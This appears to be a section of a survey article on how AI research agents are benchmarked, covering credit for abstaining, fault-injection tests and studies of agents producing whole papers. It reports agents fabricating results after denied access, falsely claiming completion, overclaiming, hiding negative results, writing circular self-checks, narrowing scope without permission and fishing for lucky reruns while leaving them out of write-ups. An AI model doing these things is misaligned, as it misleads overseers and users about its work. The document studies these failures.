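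An agent that runs out of steps has not necessarily failed to find a solution. *Permission Denied* therefore sorts failed runs into three groups: those that used at least 95 per cent of the time allowed, those that ended unusually early, and the rest, which it treats as wrong solutions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes HopRefusalBench, a search benchmark that also records running out of budget as a separate outcome.

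### Credit for stopping

An agent loses nothing by guessing if its score counts only completed tasks. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites an extreme case in which graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

A simple rule changes the incentive. Let a correct result earn 1 point, an honest failure 0, and a wrong result stated as fact −c. An agent that has a probability q of being right expects q − c(1 − q) points from answering, so it should answer only if:

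q > c / (1 + c)

With c = 0, the agent should answer if it has any chance of being right. With c = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with c = 4, more than 80 per cent. The right value of c depends on how much harm a false result would do. A false report that a job-training scheme does not work could do far more harm than a wrong guess at a file's location.

A benchmark that gives credit for stopping needs a control for agents that do nothing, which could otherwise score well. *Designing for Doubt* reports that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38 per cent on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks on which the agent should act with similar ones on which it should stop, including some that become impossible partway through. An agent that always stops or never stops fails one task in each pair.

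The case for rewarding completion is weakest when a person or a system has refused permission. Suppose the agent in the job-training study asks for confidential tax records and the server denies access. The agent could finish the analysis with another login that happened to work, but the refusal may be deliberate. A benchmark that gives full marks for any completed analysis would reward the agent for getting around it. Mazumder and Lia pass an agent after a denial only if it reports the refusal and attempts no workaround.

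Woo and colleagues tested how a coding agent responds when it is refused access to data. The agent had to fetch data and write a result file, so if the data service denied access, any result file was fabricated. With ordinary error messages, the agent wrote a file in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. When the error came with a note in a new user message, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The sample is small, but a grader that checked only for a completed file would have ranked the set-up that led to fabrication above the one that didn't.

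Tasks that an agent cannot complete also lower the maximum score. In AgentFaultBench's later experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84 of 96 runs (87.5 per cent) because the other 12 were blocked. Gupta accepts that stopping and reporting a denial may be appropriate even when the task counts as failed. Reporting recoverable and blocked cases separately would keep blocked runs from being mistaken for failures to recover.

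### Why fault tests disagree

Some studies find that agents handle faults almost perfectly, while others find that their performance collapses. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies measure different things, but the differences between their results follow a pattern.

| Test | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Time-outs, with a new chance on every call | 98.8% of tasks completed |
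| AgentCheck, four strongest agents | Visible tool errors | 39 or 40 of 40 scenarios passed |
| AgentCheck, same four agents | Stale, contradictory, wrong or empty data | 15 to 29 of 40 passed |
| Li, six frontier models | Lost acknowledgment | 0.5% duplicated |
| Li, same six models | Request still on its way | 56% duplicated |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent faults | Average score down 60% |
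| *UndoBench*, newer models | Lost acknowledgment, automatic retries | 21.5% conditional recovery |

The type of fault explains much of the disagreement. In AgentCheck, agents that passed nearly every scenario with a visible error failed many scenarios with bad data. The pass rule also contributes, because an agent can pass after a time-out or an error by acknowledging the problem, even if it doesn't complete the task.

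It also matters whether a fault persists when the agent retries. ReliabilityBench draws a new fault at random on each call, so a retry usually works, much as in Princeton's test. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, its pass rate on time-outs rose from 30 to 100 per cent. Its pass rate on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10, because the tool returns the same outdated figure each time.

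Scores can also be high because the agent met few faults. In Gupta's main experiment, the plain agent met 47 visible faults in at least 120 runs, so most runs had no visible faults. The tasks were also short, averaging two to five calls. Agents have far more trouble when recovery requires a long search through unfamiliar tools, as in PlanBench-XL.

Newer models do better on some faults but not on others. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old models, got near-perfect scores in Gupta's test, so an easy test can hide differences between generations. In Li's study, better models nearly eliminated duplicates after a lost acknowledgment. With slow requests, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25 per cent of writes, while the other frontier models duplicated 46 to 72 per cent. But when the network delivered a request twice, every frontier model produced duplicates in 74 or 75 per cent of runs, and the two weaker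 models did no worse. That fault causes no error message and gives the agent no reason to retry, so only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate.

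## Failures in complete research projects

A tester who injects a fault knows which call failed, when, and what the correct result was, but nobody knows these things in advance in a complete research project. The agent makes its own mistakes, most of which produce no error message, and its final paper may read well despite them.

### Grading a study that nobody has done

The easiest way to grade a whole study is to have agents repeat one whose result is known. PaperBench, an early model for this approach, has agents replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch and grades them with a rubric that the paper's authors helped to write. ReplicatorBench does something similar for the social sciences. FIRE-Bench, which *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses as related work, scores whether agents rediscover published findings. All three cover only questions that someone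 has already answered. Some newer benchmarks use detailed rubrics to grade research that has no known answer.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used PaperBench's rubric format for 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They recruited ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

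The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. It can use the internet and has no time limit. If it stops early, the scaffold restarts it up to five times, until the agent judges its submission complete. The agent submits a paper with its code and logs. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, checks the paper's integrity (whether it matches the work), completeness (whether all required files are there) and sufficiency (whether it meets the scientist's conditions).

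Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which passed all three checks. Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and only one was complete. The table shows six of the nine agents; the other three had no paper that passed every integrity item.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every integrity item | Completeness and sufficiency items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 83.6% |
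| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 of 15 | 66.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 of 15 | 44.3% |

The all-or-nothing rule makes these results look worse than the papers were. Each paper had about 18 integrity items. If GPT-6 Astra had a 97.8 per cent chance of passing each one independently, about two-thirds of its papers would pass them all, close to the measured 11 of 15. If papers had to pass only 90 per cent of the items in a group, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's papers would pass on integrity, eight on completeness and four on sufficiency. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, is therefore much closer to the scientists' standard than a score of zero suggests. The weaker agents fail integrity items too often for the rule to explain their results.

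### Real numbers in the wrong place

The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as "not honest". Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the same judgments and found many of the failures less dramatic. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Submissions failed the checks for hard-coded results only 1 per cent of the time.

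Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand in 18 submissions. Of 211 reported results, 158 came from the right source. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the agent's files but only for a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining 6 appeared nowhere in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81 per cent of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as its method's error.

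That percentage is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks, because an invented number would usually match something in the agents' files too. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were wrong by design, 88 per cent of these matched something in the files. Some matches were unrelated to the reported result. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, and the matching 1.57 was a time in seconds. The better evidence for misattribution is that most of the 47 numbers came from closely related results, and only a few from unrelated lines like this one.

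The same problem makes it unreliable to check reported values automatically by searching for them in the files. This check accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built to catch fabrication after tool faults starts with a similar search, but such searches work better on a short run than on thousands of result files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter checker. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files, and it certifies the number only if it fits better than ten slightly altered versions. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a third of all correctly sourced numbers, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the correctly sourced numbers,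 but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7.

### How a repair can cause a silent error

A run from AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' benchmark of 100 research tasks, shows how such an error can arise. The agent was comparing weather forecasts on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. To get the average squared error, it had to weight the squared errors at each latitude by area, add them up, and divide by the product of the sum of the weights, the number of time steps and the number of longitudes.

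Its first attempt stopped with an error message because the weights had the wrong shape. The agent corrected the multiplication, but the divisor still used the 121 latitudes instead of the 240 longitudes. The code now ran, and every error it reported was too large by the same factor:

√(240 / 121) ≈ 1.41

For the main forecast, the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres in the height of a pressure level, when the correct figure was about 26.9 metres. The mistake inflated every forecast's error by the same factor, so the ranking was still right and nothing looked odd. The agent missed the mistake in its own review.

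A fault-injection test would probably count this as a recovery, since the agent saw an error message, changed its code and finished the run. But the change replaced a visible fault with one that produced no error message, and a tester who had prepared only for the first fault would have had no check for the second.

An agent's own checks can repeat its mistakes. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. It then wrote a completion check that took the list of experiments from that script. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. The job-training agent makes the same mistake when it reruns its analysis on the same truncated file.

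Lee and colleagues read 64 runs by hand and found overly lenient checks of this kind in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

### Claims reported and claims met

Jiang and colleagues examined where in a study agents fall short. Their main task comes from a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change between sessions. They divided the paper into ten claims, each with a fixed success criterion. Four are about what the method must do, and six are about what the experiments must show. The main claim, for example, requires the decoder to beat every listed baseline on all three subjects. Nine systems worked through seven stages, from literature review to finished paper. Each system ran twice, with up to 72 hours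 per run, and two model judges scored every run.

Design and planning averaged 60.9 points out of 100, experiments 42.2, and analysis and writing 45.7. The stages have different rubrics, so some of the gap may come from stricter criteria for the experiments. Three of the systems also ran each stage separately, starting from documents based on the original paper instead of their own earlier work. Their experiment scores rose by 19 to 31 points under the same rubric, so part of the weakness came from plans and methods that the agents had produced earlier. Comparing the two modes measures this effect, which ReplicatorBench removes by giving agents prepared data.

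The systems' progress reports were unreliable. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight of the ten claims, but the judge confirmed only three for Sol and four for Astra. Sol had met its three within 16 minutes of starting the experiments. Between 46 and 91 minutes, the number of claims it reported as successful rose from three to eight, but the judge still confirmed only three.

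Repeated attempts brought results only slightly closer to the criteria. On the main claim, six attempts by Sol raised the share of variance explained for one subject from 0.49 to 0.54, which still did not meet the criterion. Agents also left most of their time unused. They were instructed to keep revising until each claim met its criterion or they had used 90 per cent of the budget, but GPT-5.5 ended one run after 18 minutes.

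False reports of completion are also common in other fields. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), from the company Apodex, tests twelve models in three scaffolds on 97 scientific workflows, from quantum chemistry to the life sciences. Each task supplies fixed inputs and requires deliverables, which may include code, data, figures and a report. In the Claude Code scaffold, the agent claimed to have finished in 75.5 per cent of failed runs. Apodex also tests its own model on these tasks (*Apodex 1.1*, 2026), so it has an interest in the rankings, though less of one in this finding.

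A claim of completion is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an agent passes 30 per cent of its tasks and always says so, and also claims completion in 75.5 per cent of the runs it fails. The chance that a run it describes as finished has passed is:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.755) = 0.36

Hearing the claim raises the user's estimate only from 30 to 36 per cent.

### Forty-five ways to fail

AutoResearchEval aims to explain why agents fail. Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers and kept tasks that an agent could carry out on a computer. They tell the agent what the field believed and which problem was unresolved, but not the paper's method or findings. Of the 100 tasks, 70 are open-ended and 30 have a measurable target. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, with up to four hours per run, which gave 800 trajectories.

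Experts read complete runs without a prepared checklist, recorded what went wrong and grouped their observations until no new types appeared. This produced 45 failure patterns, each with one cause. Most also belong to one of six research stages, but eight span several stages. A model judge then checked every run for these patterns and found 12,712 instances, about 16 per run.

Three of the four causes account for 92 per cent of the instances. Integrity failures, such as shortcuts and overclaiming, make up 33.5 per cent. Grounding failures, in which claims do not match the evidence, account for 31.0 per cent, and depth failures, such as shallow searches and passive reviews, for 27.6 per cent. Engineering failures, including crashes and broken files, make up only 7.9 per cent. Most fault-injection tests concentrate on broken tools, which would count as engineering failures.

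The table shows some of the patterns. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, and the last column gives the range across those six.

| Failure | Stage | Cause | Share of all runs | Range in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a serious flaw in review but leaves it | Review | Depth | 82.5% | 82–92% |
| Overclaims or hides negative results | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% | 72–86% |
| Draws a conclusion the method does not support | Analysis | Grounding | 77.5% | 72–81% |
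| Describes a method that differs from the code | Execution | Grounding | 72.1% | 63–87% |
| Validates in a circle or takes a shortcut | Execution | Integrity | 69.0% | 64–74% |
| Has code errors or unstable numbers | Execution | Engineering | 25.8% | 8–44% |
| Makes up results | Analysis | Grounding | 15.6% | 3–36% |

Fei and colleagues trace the three largest causes of failure to one missing ability, which they call a metacognitive loop. A human researcher checks results against the evidence, acts when the results do not hold up, and questions whether the method was sound. In their account, agents fail at all three.

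The agent in the weather run failed to check its work, whereas another agent failed to act on a problem that its review had identified. This second agent tested whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8 per cent of the variance, and the agent itself noted that over 60 per cent was typical. The agent's review called the main finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with it. Retraining the network, or adding a basic comparison that the review had asked for, would have taken little work.

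An agent can also fail to question its method. One agent was supposed to learn the solutions of differential equations from examples. The documentation for one of the equations stated the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula and got an error close to zero without reading the training data.

### Is the model at fault, or the scaffold?

Fei and colleagues attribute the missing loop to the models because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. The study's design cannot establish this because no model ran in more than one scaffold. GPT-5 mini ran only in Codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash only in Gemini CLI, and the other six models only in Claude Code. A pattern common to all eight could also come from something the three scaffolds share or from the agents' instructions.

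The instructions may have caused the most common pattern. They were to write the report, reread it as a sceptical reviewer and append a review naming its weakest point. They did not include revising the report afterwards, although a note in the output format required agents to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak. An agent that mostly followed these instructions would describe a flaw in the review and leave the report unchanged.

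A low rate of leaving known flaws in place isn't necessarily a good sign either. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60 of its 100 runs, but the judge found its self-review superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini may have left fewer known flaws in place because it found fewer flaws.

Models differed in how often they made up results, even with the same scaffold and tasks. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so in 3 runs, and Qwen3.7 Max did so in 36.

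Jiang and colleagues compare models and scaffolds more directly, running GPT-5.5 in five scaffolds and three models in one. In Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 overall, GPT-5.6 Sol 63.4 and GPT-6 Astra 70.6. With an added library of research skills, GPT-5.5 scored 43.0 or 39.2, depending on the library, and in two scaffolds designed for research it scored 37.3 and 21.4. A newer model raised the score by up to 26 points, while all four of the more specialised scaffolds lowered it. The scaffold clearly caused the lowest score, because its pipeline broke down in both runs, first on a missing software import and then on a misidentified dataset.

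These figures come from one task, and the instructions differed somewhat between scaffolds. They are good evidence that existing research scaffolds don't make up for a weaker model, but none of the comparisons included a scaffold that forces the agent to act on its own review. Fei and colleagues suggest one that would reject a report until the agent had fixed the flaw its review found or changed the claim. They note that a scaffold can't make the agent correct a problem it never wrote down, such as an overlooked hypothesis.

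*Scientist One* describes a research system designed to keep a traceable link from every claim in a paper to its evidence. Its audit of 60 papers from four systems found at least one integrity failure in every system used for comparison. A tester would need to run the same model with and without the links to show that the links themselves prevent such failures.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures with a second model and scaffold, so a quirk of one system is an unlikely explanation. Because they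 changed the model and scaffold together, however, their check cannot separate the effects of each.

### How far to trust the graders

Most of these figures depend on model judges, and the judge's instructions can affect how many failures it finds. In AutoResearchEval, an automatic checker normally required each analysis to list at least 28 problems. If an analysis failed the check, the judge had to write a new one with at least five more problems. The rules allowed shorter analyses for very limited runs, and the judge had to support each problem with evidence. Even so, the quota makes a sound study hard to recognise and partly explains the average of 16 patterns per run. It has less effect on comparisons between models, because it applied to all of them.

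Fei and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 50 runs. The judge and the experts agreed fairly well on individual patterns (κ = 0.75), and the experts confirmed 85 per cent of the patterns that the judge reported. However, the experts had also used these runs to refine the definitions, so agreement may be lower on new runs.

Access to the files seems to help considerably. The same model found 81 per cent of the patterns that the experts had marked when it could open the files and run code, but only 64 per cent from a single reading of the transcript. With file access, it also had a detailed rubric and several chances to improve its analysis, so the gain does not come from access alone. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, which introduces the benchmark ResearchArena, also gives reviewers the code with each paper. It rates papers by Codex with GPT-5.4 highest for integrity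 but lower for novelty. A reviewer who saw only the text could judge novelty but would have little basis for judging integrity.

Even judges with full access disagree about how much to accept. Jiang and colleagues' first judge, Claude Opus 5, found that the nine systems together met 14 of 90 claims in the first run and 16 in the second. GPT-6 Astra, using the same evidence and criteria, counted only 5 and 9.

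In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best scores. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6 of them. Both judges placed the agents from OpenAI first, so favouritism towards the judge's own family is an unlikely explanation for their lead. But a more lenient judge could well have failed far fewer than 114 of the 135 papers.

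The scientists' own criticisms give some reassurance that the judge is reliable. Lee and colleagues showed each original author three anonymous papers by agents and collected their criticisms. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and about 80 per cent of the major weaknesses that the rubric covered. For scientific quality and impact, the figure was 69 per cent. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", a criticism that no rubric item covered.

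This comparison starts from criticisms, so it can show when the judge misses a fault but not when it invents one. A judge that failed every item would match every criticism. To measure both kinds of error, a tester could plant known mistakes in sound runs and have the judge grade each run with and without its mistake. The planted mistakes would have to resemble natural ones, without the telltale traces found in CatchBench.

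### Natural and injected failures

Studies of complete projects reveal failures that a tester would be unlikely to think of injecting, such as a repair that introduces a wrong divisor or a completion check that copies the omissions of the script it is checking. They also show roughly how common each kind of failure is, which fault-injection studies have to assume. AutoResearchEval suggests that a realistic test for research agents would include far fewer time-outs and far more results that contradict the agent's own files.

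Natural failures are much less useful for finding causes, because there is no clean run for comparison. In *Into the Unknown*, papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours to produce, while those that failed took 9.2. The weaker agents ran for longer, and the link between run time and failure disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues allowed for differences between agents and tasks, so the gap is not good evidence that long runs cause careless reporting.

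A count of failures also cannot measure how well an agent recovers. An agent that makes ten mistakes and repairs nine may produce the same study as one that makes a single mistake and never notices it. Agents also make different mistakes, and some are easier to repair than others.

A tester could combine the two methods by using natural failures as the faults. Several agents could take over the weather study just after the faulty repair, and the same agents could also start from a copy with the correct divisor. Recovery-Bench already starts agents partway through failed runs, and the corrected copy would add the clean run it lacks. The tester could then measure how often each agent finds a mistake that a real agent made, and how often it breaks a correct calculation.

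## Changing a research plan when the evidence is uncertain

A research plan may need to change even when every tool works and nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the job-training agent has a complete but small archive, and its regression gives an effect of 4 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1 to 9. The interval includes both zero and the published 8 per cent, so the data can't rule out either. Rerunning the script would give the same answer, so the agent has to decide whether to look for more records, ask a narrower question or report that the evidence is inconclusive.

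Evidence can also contradict the plan. In the original example, the full archive gives an average effect of 8 per cent, which matches the paper. But if the agent splits the records by enrolment year, it finds about 2 per cent for early participants and 14 per cent for later ones. A regression that assumes one effect for everybody is then the wrong analysis.

Adaptive decision-making means letting new evidence change the next experiment. A tester could test for this by giving two copies of an agent the same history except for one result. If both copies reliably choose the same next experiment, that result didn't influence the choice. If they choose differently, the agent reacted to the result, but not necessarily well, so the tester also needs a standard for judging which choice was better.

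### A year in four greenhouses

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents on experiments that take months and cannot be undone. The agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for 365 days. For each crop, it fixes six settings, such as the day temperature and the hours of artificial light. A crop takes 180 days, and stopping early destroys it. The agent learns the crop's profit only at the end. When the year is over, the agent recommends one group of settings, and the benchmark scores the average profit those settings earn in three other years of weather. The crop variety and the building differ between sites, so the agent has to learn about each site from the crops it grows there.

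Ding and Feng compared the agents with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing expensive experiments. It fits a statistical model that predicts the result of any untried settings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the settings x with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, f*:

expected improvement = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

Suppose the best crop so far earned €30 per square metre. One option would almost certainly earn €31, so its expected improvement is €1. Another has a predicted profit of €29, with a standard deviation of €5. Its expected improvement is about €1.5, because it could earn far more than €30 and any result below €30 counts as zero improvement. The method therefore tries the second option.

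Three low-cost language models and the optimiser each ran campaigns on 48 previously unseen sites. The table shows the average profit from their recommendations, in euros per square metre.

| Method | Before any experiments | After the year |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

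The optimiser starts from a standard grower's settings, which earn €29.34 without any experiments. The language models ended the year close to that figure. DeepSeek fell short of the optimiser mostly because it started from a worse point, while about three-quarters of GLM's shortfall came from improving less during the year.

The optimiser had the grower's settings, which the models did not receive, and Ding and Feng had tuned it on other sites. An earlier version without these advantages scored €7.30 below the grower's settings on eight pilot sites, so the optimiser's lead depends heavily on knowledge about greenhouses. The size of the lead also depends on the simulation. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchange through the side walls on 16 sites, two models trailed the optimiser by €2.19 and €0.90, and MiMo scored slightly higher than it.

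Ding and Feng tested whether agents use evidence as it arrives by splitting each campaign in two after the first planting. In one branch the agent could read measurements of the climate, growth and harvest at any time, and in the other it saw only the totals for finished crops. The extra readings did not improve any method's result. In 94 to 100 per cent of the branches with readings, depending on the model, the agent planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the readings could not affect what it planted next.

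The calendar gives agents a good reason to wait, so this may not be a failure to adapt. A compartment planted on day 0 is free again on day 182, and the last permitted planting day is 183. An agent can complete eight crops in the year if it fills all four compartments at once, but only six if it holds two back until mid-season. If it stops a first crop early, that compartment can complete only one crop instead of two. The optimiser held two compartments back and used the readings to choose their settings, but it gained nothing from the readings either. The result is therefore better evidence that the readings had little value than that the models could not use them.

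The models also don't seem to have misread their final evidence. Ding and Feng used the other methods to make new recommendations from the records of 64 campaigns, and these were not significantly better than the originals. The starting points and the choice of experiments are therefore likelier causes of the gap.

A silent fault in the study's own code passed settings to the optimiser and to one of the agents' prediction tools in the wrong order, which roughly doubled the tool's error halfway through a crop. Correcting the order and rerunning the affected campaigns raised the optimiser's average from €31.10 to €33.62. GLM's shortfall grew from €1.43, which was not statistically significant, to €3.99.

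### Coding how agents use evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined what agents write as they work. They ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update of a belief or a commitment to a hypothesis. It also linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicts.

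One task is to identify metal ions in a solution. Suppose an agent adds chloride, sees a white solid form and proposes silver. Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia, so adding ammonia tests the hypothesis. If the solid remains, that is evidence against silver. An agent that then drops silver has updated its hypothesis, while one that still reports silver has ignored the evidence.

In 68 per cent of runs, agents gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53 per cent they stated a hypothesis that they never tested, and in 71 per cent they never updated a belief. They revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in 26 per cent of runs, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 per cent. The model's labels for these behaviours seem dependable, since on 25 runs it agreed with human annotators 95.7 per cent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6 per cent.

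These figures are shares of runs, so the 68 per cent does not mean that agents ignored 68 per cent of their evidence. Agents should not be expected to revise their hypothesis in every run, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. The labels also cover only the reasoning that an agent wrote down.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that outcome scores cannot reveal these failures, since an agent that ignores contrary evidence but happens to name the right metal gets full marks. This is true of a single score. But agents ignored evidence most often, in 82 per cent of runs, in workflow tasks such as molecular simulation, where the best agents came close to the maximum score on the guided versions. They ignored it least often, in 60 per cent of runs, in tasks that require testing hypotheses, where scores were often much lower. Either the scores missed serious flaws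 in the agents' work on workflow tasks, or much of the evidence the agents ignored there did not matter.

Repeated runs can also reveal unreliable reasoning without anyone coding the runs. On two of the chemistry tasks, pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, fell below 5 per cent within four to six runs. To test what coding adds, a tester could look at runs that reached the right answer and check whether agents that ignored evidence in those runs fail more often on a new version of the task than agents that used it.

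The paper's other main claim is that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. However, the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model writes its tool calls, so this is weak evidence about more ambitious designs. An experiment that started agents with steps copied from successful runs provides stronger evidence. One or two steps improved results in workflow tasks, but in the harder tasks the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

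### Choosing experiments more efficiently than experts

Much newer models did well in a test of choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. The main measure compares the computing time that each needed to reach the same score:

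compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. Good first guesses also raise the multiplier, so it measures adaptive decision-making only indirectly. But newer models also kept improving their solutions for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the 30-hour mark in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5. Older models often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

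The advantage does not extend to inventing new methods. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours may be too little time to invent one.

### When agents correct themselves

In the study *A Society of AI Scientists*, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a server for their papers, reviewed one another's work and exchanged messages. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. In another case, an agent editing a journal warned of flaws it had found in other submissions. Less than two minutes later, a second agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its data and withdrew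 it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

These agents could clearly change a conclusion when the evidence required it. How reliably they did so is unknown, because there is no count of uncorrected errors to compare with the 32 corrections. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but the agents still needed human guidance.

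The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement, mistaking a tool failure for a finding. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68 per cent presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect.

### Giving up on an idea too soon

How far a null result should change a plan depends on how likely the test was to detect a real effect. Suppose a method has a 50 per cent chance of working. A small test would detect a working method only 20 per cent of the time and would wrongly endorse a useless one 5 per cent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the method works is still:

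(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46

If a larger test detects a working method 90 per cent of the time, a null result from it lowers the chance that the method works to about 10 per cent. An agent that drops an idea after the small test has reacted far too strongly to the evidence.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents made major decisions too early, and the original researchers rejected both of their papers. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and ruled them all out on weak evidence within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work.

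Both agents often made smaller changes, such as rerunning experiments and adding checks, and one ran a test that overturned its own paper's main claim. But neither started over, even though its own reviews rejected every draft. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents gave too much weight to small experiments and too little to repeated criticism of the whole project. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave no option to stop without one.

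Newer models can also abandon an idea that works. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for further training a language model, and compared the results with SDPO, a published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in its training data, tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments.

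### Mistaking noise for progress

Epoch AI's main test used two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU hours. Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

When they stopped making progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. If a change has no effect and scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A grader that looked only at the sequence of experiments might have mistaken the reruns for careful replication.

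The strongest human experts in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than experts at judging whether a result is significant, even though the best model chooses experiments more efficiently.

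### Task, feedback and model

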